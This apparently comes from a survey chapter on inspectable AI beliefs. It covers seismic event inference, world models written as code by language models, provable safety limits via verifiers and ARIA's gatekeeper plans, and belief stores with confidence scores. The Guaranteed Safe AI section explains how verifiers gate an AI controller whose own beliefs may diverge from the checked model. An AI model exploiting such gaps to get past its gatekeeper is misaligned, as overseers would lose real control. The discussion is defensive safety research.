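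Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth, who published NET-VISA's design in 2013, worked in the opposite direction, modelling how events produce arrivals. An event has a location, depth, time and magnitude. Each station detects the event's waves with a probability that depends on distance and magnitude. The arrival time and direction differ from what standard physics predicts by some error. The program learns the distribution of this error for each station from events that human analysts have reviewed. Stations also produce false arrivals and pick up lingering vibrations from earlier waves. Nobody knows in advance how many events will occur in a day, so a fixed diagram cannot list all the variables. Modellers therefore often write models of this kind as programs.

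NET-VISA then infers the events from the arrivals. It proposes an event that could explain an arrival, reassigns arrivals between events, tries 100 random changes to an event's position, time and magnitude, and keeps the best. It deletes an event if the arrivals are more probable without it. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as finding the single most probable set of events given the data. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that this problem is NP-hard for Bayesian networks in general, and NET-VISA's heuristic search is not guaranteed to find the most probable set.

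The search also returns less than a full posterior. Suppose one history of the day has probability 0.4 and includes an event, while two others have probability 0.3 each and leave it out. The most probable history includes the event, although the credence in the event is only 0.4. For each event, NET-VISA stores a score that compares the probability that the event happened with the probability that its arrivals have other causes. This score is readable and useful to analysts, but it does not sum over all possible histories.

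NET-VISA is also limited by its input. It starts from arrivals that other software has already picked out, so it cannot recover a signal the other software missed. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) presents SIGVISA, a research system that works directly from the recorded waveforms and still has interpretable latent variables, such as the arrival times and amplitudes of waves.

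### What readability allowed people to check

NET-VISA's prior for an event's location comes largely from a map of past earthquakes. This raised a concern during its evaluation that the model might miss a secret test in a place where earthquakes never happen. The model gives every location some probability, however, and evaluators could look up the location term separately. For North Korea's 2013 test, that term was −12.7 on a logarithmic scale, but the evidence from the arrivals easily outweighed it, and the total event score was 821.5.

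The prior could matter more for a faint event with few arrivals. Arora, Arora and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a uniform prior, which makes all locations equally likely. The program found more of the events in the analysts' bulletins, but it also produced a great many spurious ones. Because the prior was a separate part of the model, the researchers could change it alone and measure the effect.

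NET-VISA has done better than the older program, Global Association, in operational comparisons. From July 2018 to July 2019, its automatic list contained 86% of the events in the analysts' reviewed bulletin, compared with 70% for Global Association's list. The bulletin had no match for 53% of the events on NET-VISA's list and 56% of those on Global Association's. Some of these unmatched events were real, because the bulletin leaves out events that too few stations recorded.

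Analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018 to suggest events that the standard list lacks. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared 1,200 days after the change with two earlier periods of the same length. Analysts accepted 4.6% more events after the change, an increase of about seven a day. This comparison cannot exclude other causes, but Ali and colleagues note that the standard automatic list shrank slightly over the same years, which they attribute to fewer earthquakes.

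The program originally relearned most of its seismic priors every week from recent data, and experts worried that a training error could disrupt operations. Shashkin and colleagues therefore trained it on about ten years of data and kept the resulting priors fixed for long periods. In a test on eight weeks of events, the program found 78.0% of analysts' events, up from 77.0%. The gain is small, but fixed priors also mean that the model people inspect is still in use the following week.

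In 2025 the CTBTO's technical working group accepted a proposal for analysts to start their review from this version's list instead of Global Association's. The CTBTO describes this as an approved plan for its provisional operations and does not report that the switch is complete. Under the plan, human analysts will still review the events before the centre issues its reviewed bulletin.

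## World models written as code, and models written for proof

A *probabilistic program* is ordinary code in which some lines make random choices and others state evidence. Each run produces one possible world. The evidence rules out the worlds that don't fit it, and a query computes how often something is true in the worlds that remain. Because a loop can create new variables each time it repeats, the program can model events whose number isn't known in advance, such as a day's earthquakes.

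### Six lines and a query

This program describes a rower who may or may not be strong, and who doesn't always try hard:

```
strong = flip(0.3)
def wins():
    lazy = flip(0.2)
    return flip(0.9 if strong and not lazy else 0.4)
condition(wins())
query(wins())
```

flip(0.3) returns true with probability 0.3. The program samples once whether the rower is strong, but samples again for each race whether she is lazy. She wins with probability 0.9 if she is strong and not lazy, and with probability 0.4 otherwise. The fifth line records that she won her first race, and the sixth queries whether she will win her next.

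The simplest method of inference is *rejection sampling*, the method already described for the chemical plant. In 10,000 runs the rower wins the first race about 5,200 times, and in about 3,040 of those she also wins the second. The answer is 3,040/5,200, or about 0.58. Without the evidence of the first win, it would have been 0.52. The first win raises the answer because it suggests that she is strong. Changing the last line to query(strong) shows that the credence that she is strong rises from 0.3 to 0.46.

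A reader can dispute the code's numbers or its structure, such as the assumption that a rower who was lazy in one race is no more likely to be lazy in the next. Inference can be as slow as in a Bayesian network, but the same inference method works for any program in the language, so the modeller can add injuries or bad weather without inventing a new one.

### Language models as model writers

Experts used to have to write these programs, which limited coverage to what they had time to model. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write them instead. Their system takes a short story about a tug-of-war, canoe race or biathlon and writes a small program for that story alone.

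The system first translates the story's observations and questions into condition and query lines, using variables it hasn't defined yet. It then writes the background knowledge that seems relevant in English (for example, stronger athletes tend to row faster) and lists which quantities depend on which. From this it writes the definitions that the condition and query lines need, and it computes the answers by rejection sampling. The language model scores several candidates at the earlier stages, but at the last stage the system keeps the first program that runs and returns an answer.

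Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's in three experiments. In the first, 78 participants read stories that explained in detail how the sport worked. In the second, 80 participants had to fill in most of that from their own knowledge. For the third, the researchers asked other people to invent remarks that would change their predictions, such as news of an injury, and added these to the stories. Another 20 people then judged the resulting stories. Each story came with eight related questions about the athletes and future matches.

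In all three experiments, the synthesised programs matched people's answers better than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned in text first. The programs generally agreed with people about as closely as two halves of the human participants agreed with each other.

This is good evidence that a language model can write usable probability models for situations nobody modelled in advance, but the experiments compared the credences with human opinion, so they don't show whether the credences are accurate. The final check is also weak, because a program that ignores a remark about an old, slow oar still runs. Wong and colleagues describe the ideal answer as one that uses all of a reasoner's background knowledge, which their system approximates with a small part of that knowledge. An inspector can read the part that went into the program, but the rest stays in the language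 model's weights, along with whatever led the model to leave it out.

Writing a new program for each problem also limits coherence. The eight answers about one story are consistent because they come from one program. If someone asked about the same rower on another day, the system might write a program with different assumptions, and the two credences could conflict.

### How an agent learns a program from experience

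An agent can also use code to predict what its actions will do. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the language model writes the code and running the code produces the predictions, so people can inspect and replay the world model separately from the network that wrote it. An early example is the agent in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), which keeps a Python program with one function that predicts the next state of the world and another that predicts the reward.

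Suppose the agent is a simulated household robot. It learns in a loop:

1. It takes some actions, at first at random, and records the state before and after each one, with any reward.
2. GPT-4 reads a sample of these records and proposes a program that would explain them.
3. The system runs the program on every record. The program might predict that the robot will be holding a cup after it reaches into a cabinet, when the record shows a closed cabinet and an empty hand.
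4. GPT-4 gets its program back with the failed cases and repairs it, here by adding a condition that the cabinet must be open. The system repeats this until the program fits all the records.
5. A planner uses the program to try out sequences of actions in simulation, and the robot takes the first step of the best one. If the result contradicts the program, repair starts again.

Tang and colleagues' agent learned this rule about closed containers, and its household program grew to more than 250 lines. They also tested the design on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After 50 actions, the agent's program let it solve levels with more boxes. A language model that chose every move itself solved about 15% of basic levels, and *deep reinforcement learning*, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes.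 GPT-4's training data almost certainly included material about Sokoban, so the researchers added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned to model those too.

As a belief store, the program has two weaknesses. It predicts exactly one next state, so its credence in any outcome is 1 or 0. It is also optimistic by design, since when several programs fit the records, the system selects one in which the planner can reach a reward. If the task is to open a door with a key the agent has never found, the system may adopt a program in which touching the key earns a reward.

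This rule encourages useful exploration, and without it the agent earned no reward on the household tasks. But an inspector reading the code would find a claim about rewards with no evidence behind it. The claim is faithful in the sense that the planner acts on it, but it is in the store because it gave the agent something to try.

### Weights over many programs

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones. Each is a rule, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". GPT-4o writes the rules after reading short stretches of a video game. The system turns each rule into a probability distribution that puts most of its weight on the value the rule predicts and a little on every other value. A rule that doesn't apply gives every value the same probability. The world model then multiplies the distributions together:

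$$p(o_{t+1}\mid \text{history})\ \propto\ \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

Here o<sub>t+1</sub> is the next observation, p<sub>i</sub> is the distribution from rule i, and the exponent θ<sub>i</sub> is that rule's weight. Suppose a player on a ladder can move up, stay still or move down. One rule gives these options probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If both weights are 1, the model gives "up" and "still" about 0.47 each. If the first rule's weight is 2 instead, the model gives "up" about 0.88 and "still" about 0.11.

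The system chooses the weights that make the recorded play most probable and deletes rules whose weights fall below 0.01. It repeats this whenever new records arrive, so a bad rule loses its influence without anyone repairing it.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games. It started from a demonstration of less than a minute and was allowed at most 3,000 further steps of play. In Pong, the score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores 100 points for reaching a key, which takes at least 100 actions.

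| Method | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

The 100 makes the method look more reliable than it was. The researchers ran the planner three times on each world model, and only 5 of 9 attempts at Montezuma's Revenge succeeded. On randomly chosen frames of that game, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. The model also depended on a separate program to list the objects on the screen, which the researchers had to correct by hand for each game.

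WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and allowed the player to fly around the map. PoE-World's model captured platforms and ladders in more than 4,000 lines. Each of its rules is short enough to read, but tracing a single credence can require finding every rule that applied and its weight.

These designs derive credences from different sources. The rowing program derives them from its random choices, so a reader can ask about any named variable, including the rower's strength. PoE-World uses weights, but each weight is an exponent, not the probability that a rule is true. The model therefore has a credence that the player will move up next, but no credence in the general rule that ladders move players up. It also treats each attribute of each object as independent once the history is known, so it can't represent a case in which exactly one of two skulls will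 move.

Averaging over complete programs would give each one a credence of its own. For programs T<sub>j</sub> and data D, the credence in a statement s is

$$P(s\mid D)=\sum_j P(s\mid T_j)\,P(T_j\mid D)$$

If one program has probability 0.7 and predicts harm with probability 0.01, and another has probability 0.3 and predicts harm with probability 0.5, the overall credence in harm is 0.157. A reader can see that nearly all of it comes from the second program, and can ask what evidence would rule that program out. The exact calculation is infeasible for a rich programming language because it would have to cover every possible program.

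### Later systems, and rules that rarely matter

Researchers have since moved to harder environments. *CASSANDRA* (2026) models worlds with more complicated randomness by combining code with causal relationships that a language model proposes. It criticises PoE-World and a later system, OneLife, for handling only distributions over separate categories. *Mind-Studio* (2026) applies code models to games with hidden information. Its repair loop shows the language model up to 20 wrong predictions at a time and stops after at most three rounds, so a program can be used with known errors.

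*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) tests the approach on a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent writes a Python model of the game, checks it against its observations, simplifies the code, and plans in the model before making real moves. It completely solved 8 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and 15 with GPT-5.5, though results varied from run to run. The increase came with a better language model, and the researchers had not yet tested the system with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much the readable model contributed.

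A program can match the observations it is checked against and still lead to poor decisions. In 2025, Lehrach and colleagues had language models turn the rules of board games into code, and accepted the code if it predicted the results of random moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that passing this test does not show that a model is good enough to play with. A chess program that lacked the rule for promoting pawns would correctly predict the results of almost every move in a short random game, but would misjudge endgames. In PoE-World, removing the constraints that exclude physically impossible scenes barely changed predictive accuracy, but reduced the number of successful attempts at Montezuma's Revenge from 5 to 2.

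The gap matters for safety because serious harms are also usually rare in the data. A planner can worsen the problem because it searches for the actions with the best predicted results, and some of those predictions will be favorable only because the model is wrong.

### Proving a limit on harm

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a proof, which is a higher standard than a good record of predictions. They combine a world model with a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes in the model's terms, and a verifier, which proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The proof might show that harm never happens in the model, or that its probability stays below some limit.

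A storm-water tank shows how such a proof can work. The tank overflows at level 10, and its level is now 2. In the world model, when the AI system controls the pumps, the level each hour falls by one with probability 2/3 or rises by one with probability 1/3. The specification requires the probability that the tank overflows before it empties to be below 0.01.

The verifier doesn't have to simulate the tank. It can use a *certificate*, a formula that gives each level s a danger score, in this case V(s) = 2<sup>s−10</sup>. The score is never negative and equals 1 at the point of overflow. For every level between empty and full, its expected value an hour later is

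$$\tfrac13\cdot 2^{\,s-9}+\tfrac23\cdot 2^{\,s-11}=2^{\,s-10}$$

The average score therefore never rises. Since every overflow contributes a score of 1 to the average, the probability of overflow can't be higher than the starting score. At level 2 the starting score is 2<sup>−8</sup>, about 0.004, so the controller passes. Finding a suitable formula may be hard, but a small, trusted program can check one quickly.

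Suppose the modeller underestimated the rain, and the level is in fact equally likely to rise or fall. The true probability of overflow is then 0.2, fifty times the proved limit. The proof is still valid, but the model's figure of 1/3 is wrong, and no proof about the model can show that.

A reader of this model can ask for the risk at any water level, or see how the limit changes with heavier rain. The model's credence in an overflow is its own probability of about 0.003, not the limit. A reader can't use the model to answer questions about a blocked drain if nobody included one. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. Meeting that requirement depends heavily on knowing in advance what is relevant.

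In this framework, people can read the beliefs in the verifier's model, but the AI system may not share them. Dalrymple and colleagues do not specify how developers build the system, so it could be an opaque neural network. For example, the pump controller could have learned from its sensors that the drain is blocked while the verifier's model still assumed it was clear. The verifier uses the readable credences to decide whether to allow or block the controller, so they faithfully show the basis for that decision. They may not show why the controller chose its plan.

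Dalrymple and colleagues say one way to build the world model is to have language models write probabilistic programs, and they expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty. On their scale from 0 to 5, such a program could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. At level 2, people test a learned model less strictly than in a full audit, by checking whether it gives enough credence to models scientists have already proposed. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the system to be safe in every possible world.

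### Can anyone validate the model?

One objection is that nobody can show that a model of an economy or a crowd is accurate enough to support a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a strong version of this objection, that the world is too complex or chaotic for a sufficiently accurate model to exist even in principle.

They reply first that the model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. This guarantee is more realistic, but it can be very weak. If ε is one in a thousand and there are 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 0.37. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which raises the question of validation again.

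Dalrymple and colleagues next reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but it is not evidence that people could read those models or that a verifier could use them. They concede that readability and accuracy may conflict in models of human behaviour. There, they suggest specifying a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A larger set makes the proof safer to rely on but limits what the system can do, so a car that has to allow for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment will hardly move.

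Finally, they argue that the objection applies to every safety method, because all such methods rest on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is their best reply, and it also supports making an AI system's beliefs readable. An engineer can find the 1/3 in the tank model and compare it with rainfall records. But the reply only defends the method as a way to expose assumptions, and a proof that limits harm in the real world also needs those assumptions to be true.

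### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has been trying to build the tools for this approach since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

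In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, the programme cancelled its competition to fund a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use its tools. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants.

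Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She reports that £18 million moved from training AI models to the toolkit. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall protecting connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. An earlier American programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard, but the work of proving such software correct grew steeply with its size. ARIA is counting on AI to do much of that work.

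Cybersecurity also makes validation easier, because a program's code specifies much of its behaviour exactly, while a river or a crowd has no such specification. The toolkit is meant to cover those systems too. Engineers describe water levels with differential equations, random faults with Markov processes, and valve switching with automata, which jump between a limited number of states. Ammann wants a common mathematical foundation in which people and AI agents can write and combine all of these models, along with the neural networks that may control the system. This foundation draws on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine, and treats each kind of model as a diagram of related parts.

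The foundation is also supposed to handle *Knightian uncertainty*, in which nobody has grounds for a single probability. A query about the tank might return "between 0.004 and 0.2", where an ordinary probabilistic program would have to return a single number. Specifications could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, much like the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose.

The toolkit would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects that AI agents can search, and its database would accept a theorem only if a checker confirmed the proof. As AI agents take over the proofs, people would focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, Ammann suggests verification may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. That would be a much weaker guarantee than a proved limit on harm, since a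 consistent model can still be false.

The thesis is a plan, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Among other things, it proposes validating the model with software that would compare it with new observations while the system runs and warn people of any mismatch. In the tank, 50 rises in 100 hours would be strong evidence against a model that predicts about 33. But if rises and falls are equally likely, a tank that starts at level 2 overflows or empties after 16 hours on average, so the software would need records from earlier storms.

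## Stores of sentences with confidence levels

Code can represent only what somebody, or some language model, has turned into variables. An agent can instead keep its beliefs as ordinary sentences, each with a confidence and the evidence for it. An agent that looks after a water pump might store this entry:

> The pump overheats when the inlet filter is dirty. Confidence: 0.7. Evidence: temperature logs of 3 and 9 May.

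Anyone who reads English can read the entries, and the agent can add a sentence on any subject. But a list of sentences with confidence levels doesn't specify a joint probability distribution, so if the confidence in one entry falls to 0.2, a related entry such as "cleaning the filter will prevent overheating" keeps its old confidence until another program compares the two.

### Adding, revising, checking and retrieving

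A language model typically adds a belief by reading a new observation, writing a conclusion and giving it a confidence. The agent memory in *Belief Memory* (2026) then checks whether the store already contains that conclusion. If so, it attaches the new evidence to the existing entry and combines the two numbers using the *noisy-OR* rule. For example, a stored confidence of 0.7 and new evidence of strength 0.5 give 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.85. The rule treats each report as independent, so ten copies of one engineer's remark would raise the confidence almost to 1.

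A system that revises its beliefs needs a rule for when to accept new information. The system in *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) accepts a user's correction if its confidence in the stored belief is below 0.75 or if documents it retrieves support the correction. Otherwise it keeps the belief and logs the refusal. Logicians have studied such choices since the 1980s, and their best-known theory recommends *minimal change*, or giving up as little as possible. According to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), real agents cannot apply that theory directly. It assumes that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, which makes the store infinite, and that the agent always accepts new information.

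Comparing sentences in pairs can miss a contradiction. "The spare pump is in the shed", "everything in the shed burned in May" and "the spare pump has never been damaged" conflict only when all three are taken together. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) describes a method that finds the smallest conflicting groups, then removes as few sentences as possible so that every group loses at least one. If the sentence about the fire belongs to two such groups, removing it repairs both. A language model judges whether each group is consistent, so its mistakes carry over into the repair. The method in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a logic solver to find the conflict. A language model then tries to change or weaken the newest conclusion, and retracts earlier ones only if that fails.

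A large store won't fit into a language model's prompt, so a retrieval program selects the sentences that seem relevant to each decision. An inspector who reads the whole store may therefore find a belief that played no part in the decision.

### BeliefBank and the least costly repair

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) attached a store of this kind to Macaw, a question-answering language model. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements in the test. It also accepted many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", so only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

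BeliefBank records each of Macaw's answers as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight based on Macaw's confidence. The researchers supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", drawn mostly from a database of common knowledge. Breaking a rule adds a penalty, and changing one of Macaw's answers adds a penalty equal to that answer's weight. A constraint solver then finds the labels with the lowest total penalty.

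In this example, the model accepts "a swallow is a bird" with weight 0.9, "a swallow is a fish" with weight 0.6, and "a swallow has feathers" with weight 0.8. One rule, with a penalty of 1, forbids anything from being both a bird and a fish. Another, with a penalty of 0.7, requires anything with feathers to be a bird. The middle column below gives the total penalty for each repair. The last column gives the total when the third sentence is instead "a swallow has gills" and the second rule is "anything with gills is a fish", with the same weight and penalty.

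| Repair | Third sentence: feathers | Third sentence: gills |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reject "bird" | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Reject "fish" | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |
| Reject the third sentence | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 |

Rejecting two or more sentences adds a penalty of at least 1.4 in either case. The solver correctly rejects "fish" when the store contains the sentence about feathers, but when it contains the one about gills instead, the solver rejects "bird" and leaves a consistent description of a swallow as a fish. BeliefBank made a real mistake of this kind. Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed the answer because rats catch mice, have tails, and share other features with cats.

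The system also uses the revised beliefs when it asks Macaw new questions, adding three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant to each prompt. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but changed its answer when the prompt included the statement that swallows are not fish. A false belief in the prompt can also cause new errors. When the prompt included "a poodle is not a mammal", Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog.

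Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Accuracy, scored out of 100 with penalties for both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, rose from 69.3 to 85.8 with the solver alone and to 86.6 with both mechanisms. Consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied, rose from 72.5% to 96.0% with the solver alone. The accuracy gain probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers used the same rules to work out many of the reference answers.

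In another small experiment, a person corrected every false belief in the store, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections. Making the same corrections in the model's weights would be harder.

### REFLEX lets the model supply its own rules

Hand-collected rules limited BeliefBank to simple facts. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, which gets the rules from the language model. In one of the paper's examples, a model answered yes when asked whether giraffes give live birth and whether spiders do, with higher confidence for spiders. REFLEX prompts the model for reasons for an answer, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". It then uses further prompts to check whether the model rates each reason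 as true and whether it accepts that the reasons imply the answer. Repeating this for the reasons themselves and adding the negation of every sentence produces a graph that averages more than 350 nodes per question. The solver can reject a sentence or a rule, whichever carries the smaller penalty.

On three sets of multiple-choice questions, consistency rose from between 86% and 88% to about 96%. Accuracy barely changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9%, from 74.0% to 75.0%, and from 80.2% to 80.0%. Consistency alone does little for accuracy if the model never produces a fact it needs. In one case, REFLEX concluded that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung because the graph lacked the rule that one lung is enough. Missing rules contributed to about 30% of the 50 errors the researchers examined, and uncorrected false beliefs to another 30%.

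REFLEX takes its answer from the repaired graph, so the graph faithfully shows how the whole system chose its answer. Kassner and colleagues do not claim that it also shows the reasoning inside the language model that filled the graph.

The graph also contains more information about uncertainty than the solver returns. Its penalties give every combination of labels a probability proportional to e<sup>−penalty</sup>. In the swallow example with feathers, summing over all eight combinations gives a credence of 0.48 that the swallow is a fish. The solver returns only the most probable combination, in which "fish" is false. NET-VISA's search for the most probable history has the same limitation.

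### Belief records in current agents

Language models can now maintain such records. In the agent memory described in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), a language model updates opinions, each with a statement, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a date. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) objects that the system cannot reconstruct why a confidence fell, because a single number does not preserve the evidence behind it. *LProp* (2026) adds that an agent that passes on only a score loses the alternatives it would need to reconsider later.

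*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that searches the web and, after each step, rewrites a record containing a probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. On 400 forecasting questions, adding the record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0, from baselines of about 70 out of 100. GPT-5.4 showed no clear gain.

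In a smaller test, the agent discarded its older history and kept only the latest record, action and result. It scored 75.1, against 72.7 with the full history, a difference that could be chance. An exact belief state makes the history unnecessary, and here replacing the history with a written approximation did no measurable harm. But the updates aren't exact, because a language model writes each new probability directly. When Murphy replaced this with explicit Bayesian updating, using likelihoods estimated by the language model, the forecasts became less accurate.

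*Credo* (Lu, Crotty and Çetintemel, 2026), a database demonstration, presents a system of the same name that lets developers write rules, called policies, that act on beliefs. In its example, a system for answering questions about company accounts retrieves documents, generates an answer and verifies it. Programs called extractors produce each belief as a value with a confidence. One extractor uses a language model to check whether the retrieved documents contain the needed information. If the value is "incorrect" with a confidence of at least 0.8, a policy requires Credo to discard the evidence and any answer based on it, then search again by a different method.

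The search component receives only new settings, not the belief itself. Credo logs each belief and each policy it triggers, so a reader can see which number caused the second search. This is strong evidence of faithfulness, but only for this decision. The beliefs are mostly about the current job, such as how hard a question is, and the language model that writes the answer can still draw on anything in its weights. Lu and colleagues report no measurements of Credo's performance.

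### Belief-Calibrated Optimization

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) test a belief file more thoroughly in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*. A coding agent improves the program around another language model, such as its prompts, tools and memory, while the model's weights stay fixed. After each edit, the coding agent sees which tasks passed and how. Ordinarily it starts each round without a record of its earlier conclusions, but Belief-Calibrated Optimization gives it a file of beliefs about how edits affect the results.

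Each entry has seven fields:

- a claim that an experiment could refute
- the conditions under which it applies
- a confidence from 0 to 1
- a status: hypothesis, confirmed or refuted
- supporting evidence
- contradictory evidence
- the approximate number of observed failures that the claim explains

The file starts empty, and the instructions forbid the agent from filling it with guesses. Before every edit, the agent writes down which belief the edit tests and how it expects the edit to affect a group of tasks. After the test, it compares this prediction with the results and execution records, and revises the relevant entries.

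In one run, the file contained the belief that long histories were making useful evidence hard to find. The agent predicted that answering from a short summary would raise the score on the affected tasks by at least 0.10. The change fixed five tasks but broke four, because the summary replaced answers that were already right. In the next round, the agent used the summary only when the main answer was missing or unusable. Five more tasks passed, no previously passing task failed, and the share of training tasks passed rose from 45% to 57.5%.

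An improved score does not automatically raise the agent's confidence in a belief. After another edit, the score changed, but the execution records contained no evidence that the new mechanism had run, so the agent marked the experiment void and left the belief unchanged.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with the same coding agent without the file. These are the percentages of tasks passed on sets that the agent had not used during its search:

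| Benchmark | Original program | Edited without file | Edited with file |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-s, long conversations | 14.8 | 53.3 | 60.8 |
| LoCoMo, long conversations | 29.5 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| GAIA, research with tools | 28.3 | 34.3 | 49.5 |
| AppWorld, everyday apps | 69.4 | 76.6 | 79.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command line | 47.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |

All five rows show a gain, but each comparison uses one run per method, and the last gain is small for a test of 66 tasks. For the first two rows, the researchers also picked whichever of three candidates scored best on these same tasks.

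A separate experiment tested whether the file's content mattered. Fresh predictors had to forecast which question types 40 past edits would help or hurt. When they had the real file, 54% of the types they expected to improve did improve, compared with 46% when they had a copy with falsified findings and 44% when they had no file. The edits came from only four runs, too few to rule out chance. It is also uncertain whether this format works better than ordinary notes. In three short runs of each method, the best training score averaged 47% with the belief file, 43% with free-form notes and 43% with neither, but scores varied more within each method than between methods.

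The coding agent was also poor at predicting the effects of its own edits. In two runs totaling 60 rounds, it predicted a net improvement every time, partly because the instructions asked for one. Edits often worsened performance on some types of question.

### Where the numbers come from

The belief file uses no formula for confidence. In one published example, a "confirmed" claim has 0.96, a "hypothesis" has 0.91, and a "refuted" claim has 0.26. If these numbers were probabilities, the refuted claim would have about a one in four chance of being true. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the file is a language model's summary of evidence, not a calibrated posterior. *Belief Memory* similarly describes its numbers as scores for ranking and updating.

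Even if a store calculates its confidences properly, they can depend heavily on guesses, such as how often reports are wrong. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents a memory called Nous that updates by Bayes' rule. It might assign a credence of 0.08 to Google as a user's employer and 0.87 to another company. If the system assumes that reports are wrong 1% of the time, a single report of "Google" raises the credence for Google to about 0.95.

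Singh found the Bayesian update no more accurate than keeping the latest value on a standard test of memory for conversations. Once the system estimated each statement's reliability from its wording, the update helped on a test he built with contradictory and outdated statements, scoring 100 against 67. But this method gave a confidently worded false statement a reliability of 0.96. Capping reliability according to the source blocked large numbers of such statements, as long as the system could track where each one came from.

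Another option is to keep the arithmetic outside the language model. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate simulator in which a fixed formula adds up the stored arguments for and against a proposition, and the language model receives the result as an instruction. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar separation. A reader can check every step of the sum in *Belief Engine*. But each argument's weight comes from a rating of its quality, so a false argument can count for more than a true one if it is more persuasive.

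### The beliefs that stay in the weights

An inspector who deletes a sentence from the store does not delete it from the language model. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread over its explicit memory, retrieved text, summaries and model parameters, which makes revising them harder. The pump agent's file might give 0.9 to "this valve opens anticlockwise", while its language model learned from thousands of manuals that such valves open clockwise. The agent might then turn the valve clockwise to open it, despite what its file shows.

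Experiments with conflicting information suggest this is a real risk. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that all the models tested did worse when their answers had to contradict what they had learned in training, except on tasks that required no knowledge. *TASK Memory* (2026) describes agents that have the right entry in memory but ignore it, apply it to the wrong thing, or answer from an outdated version.

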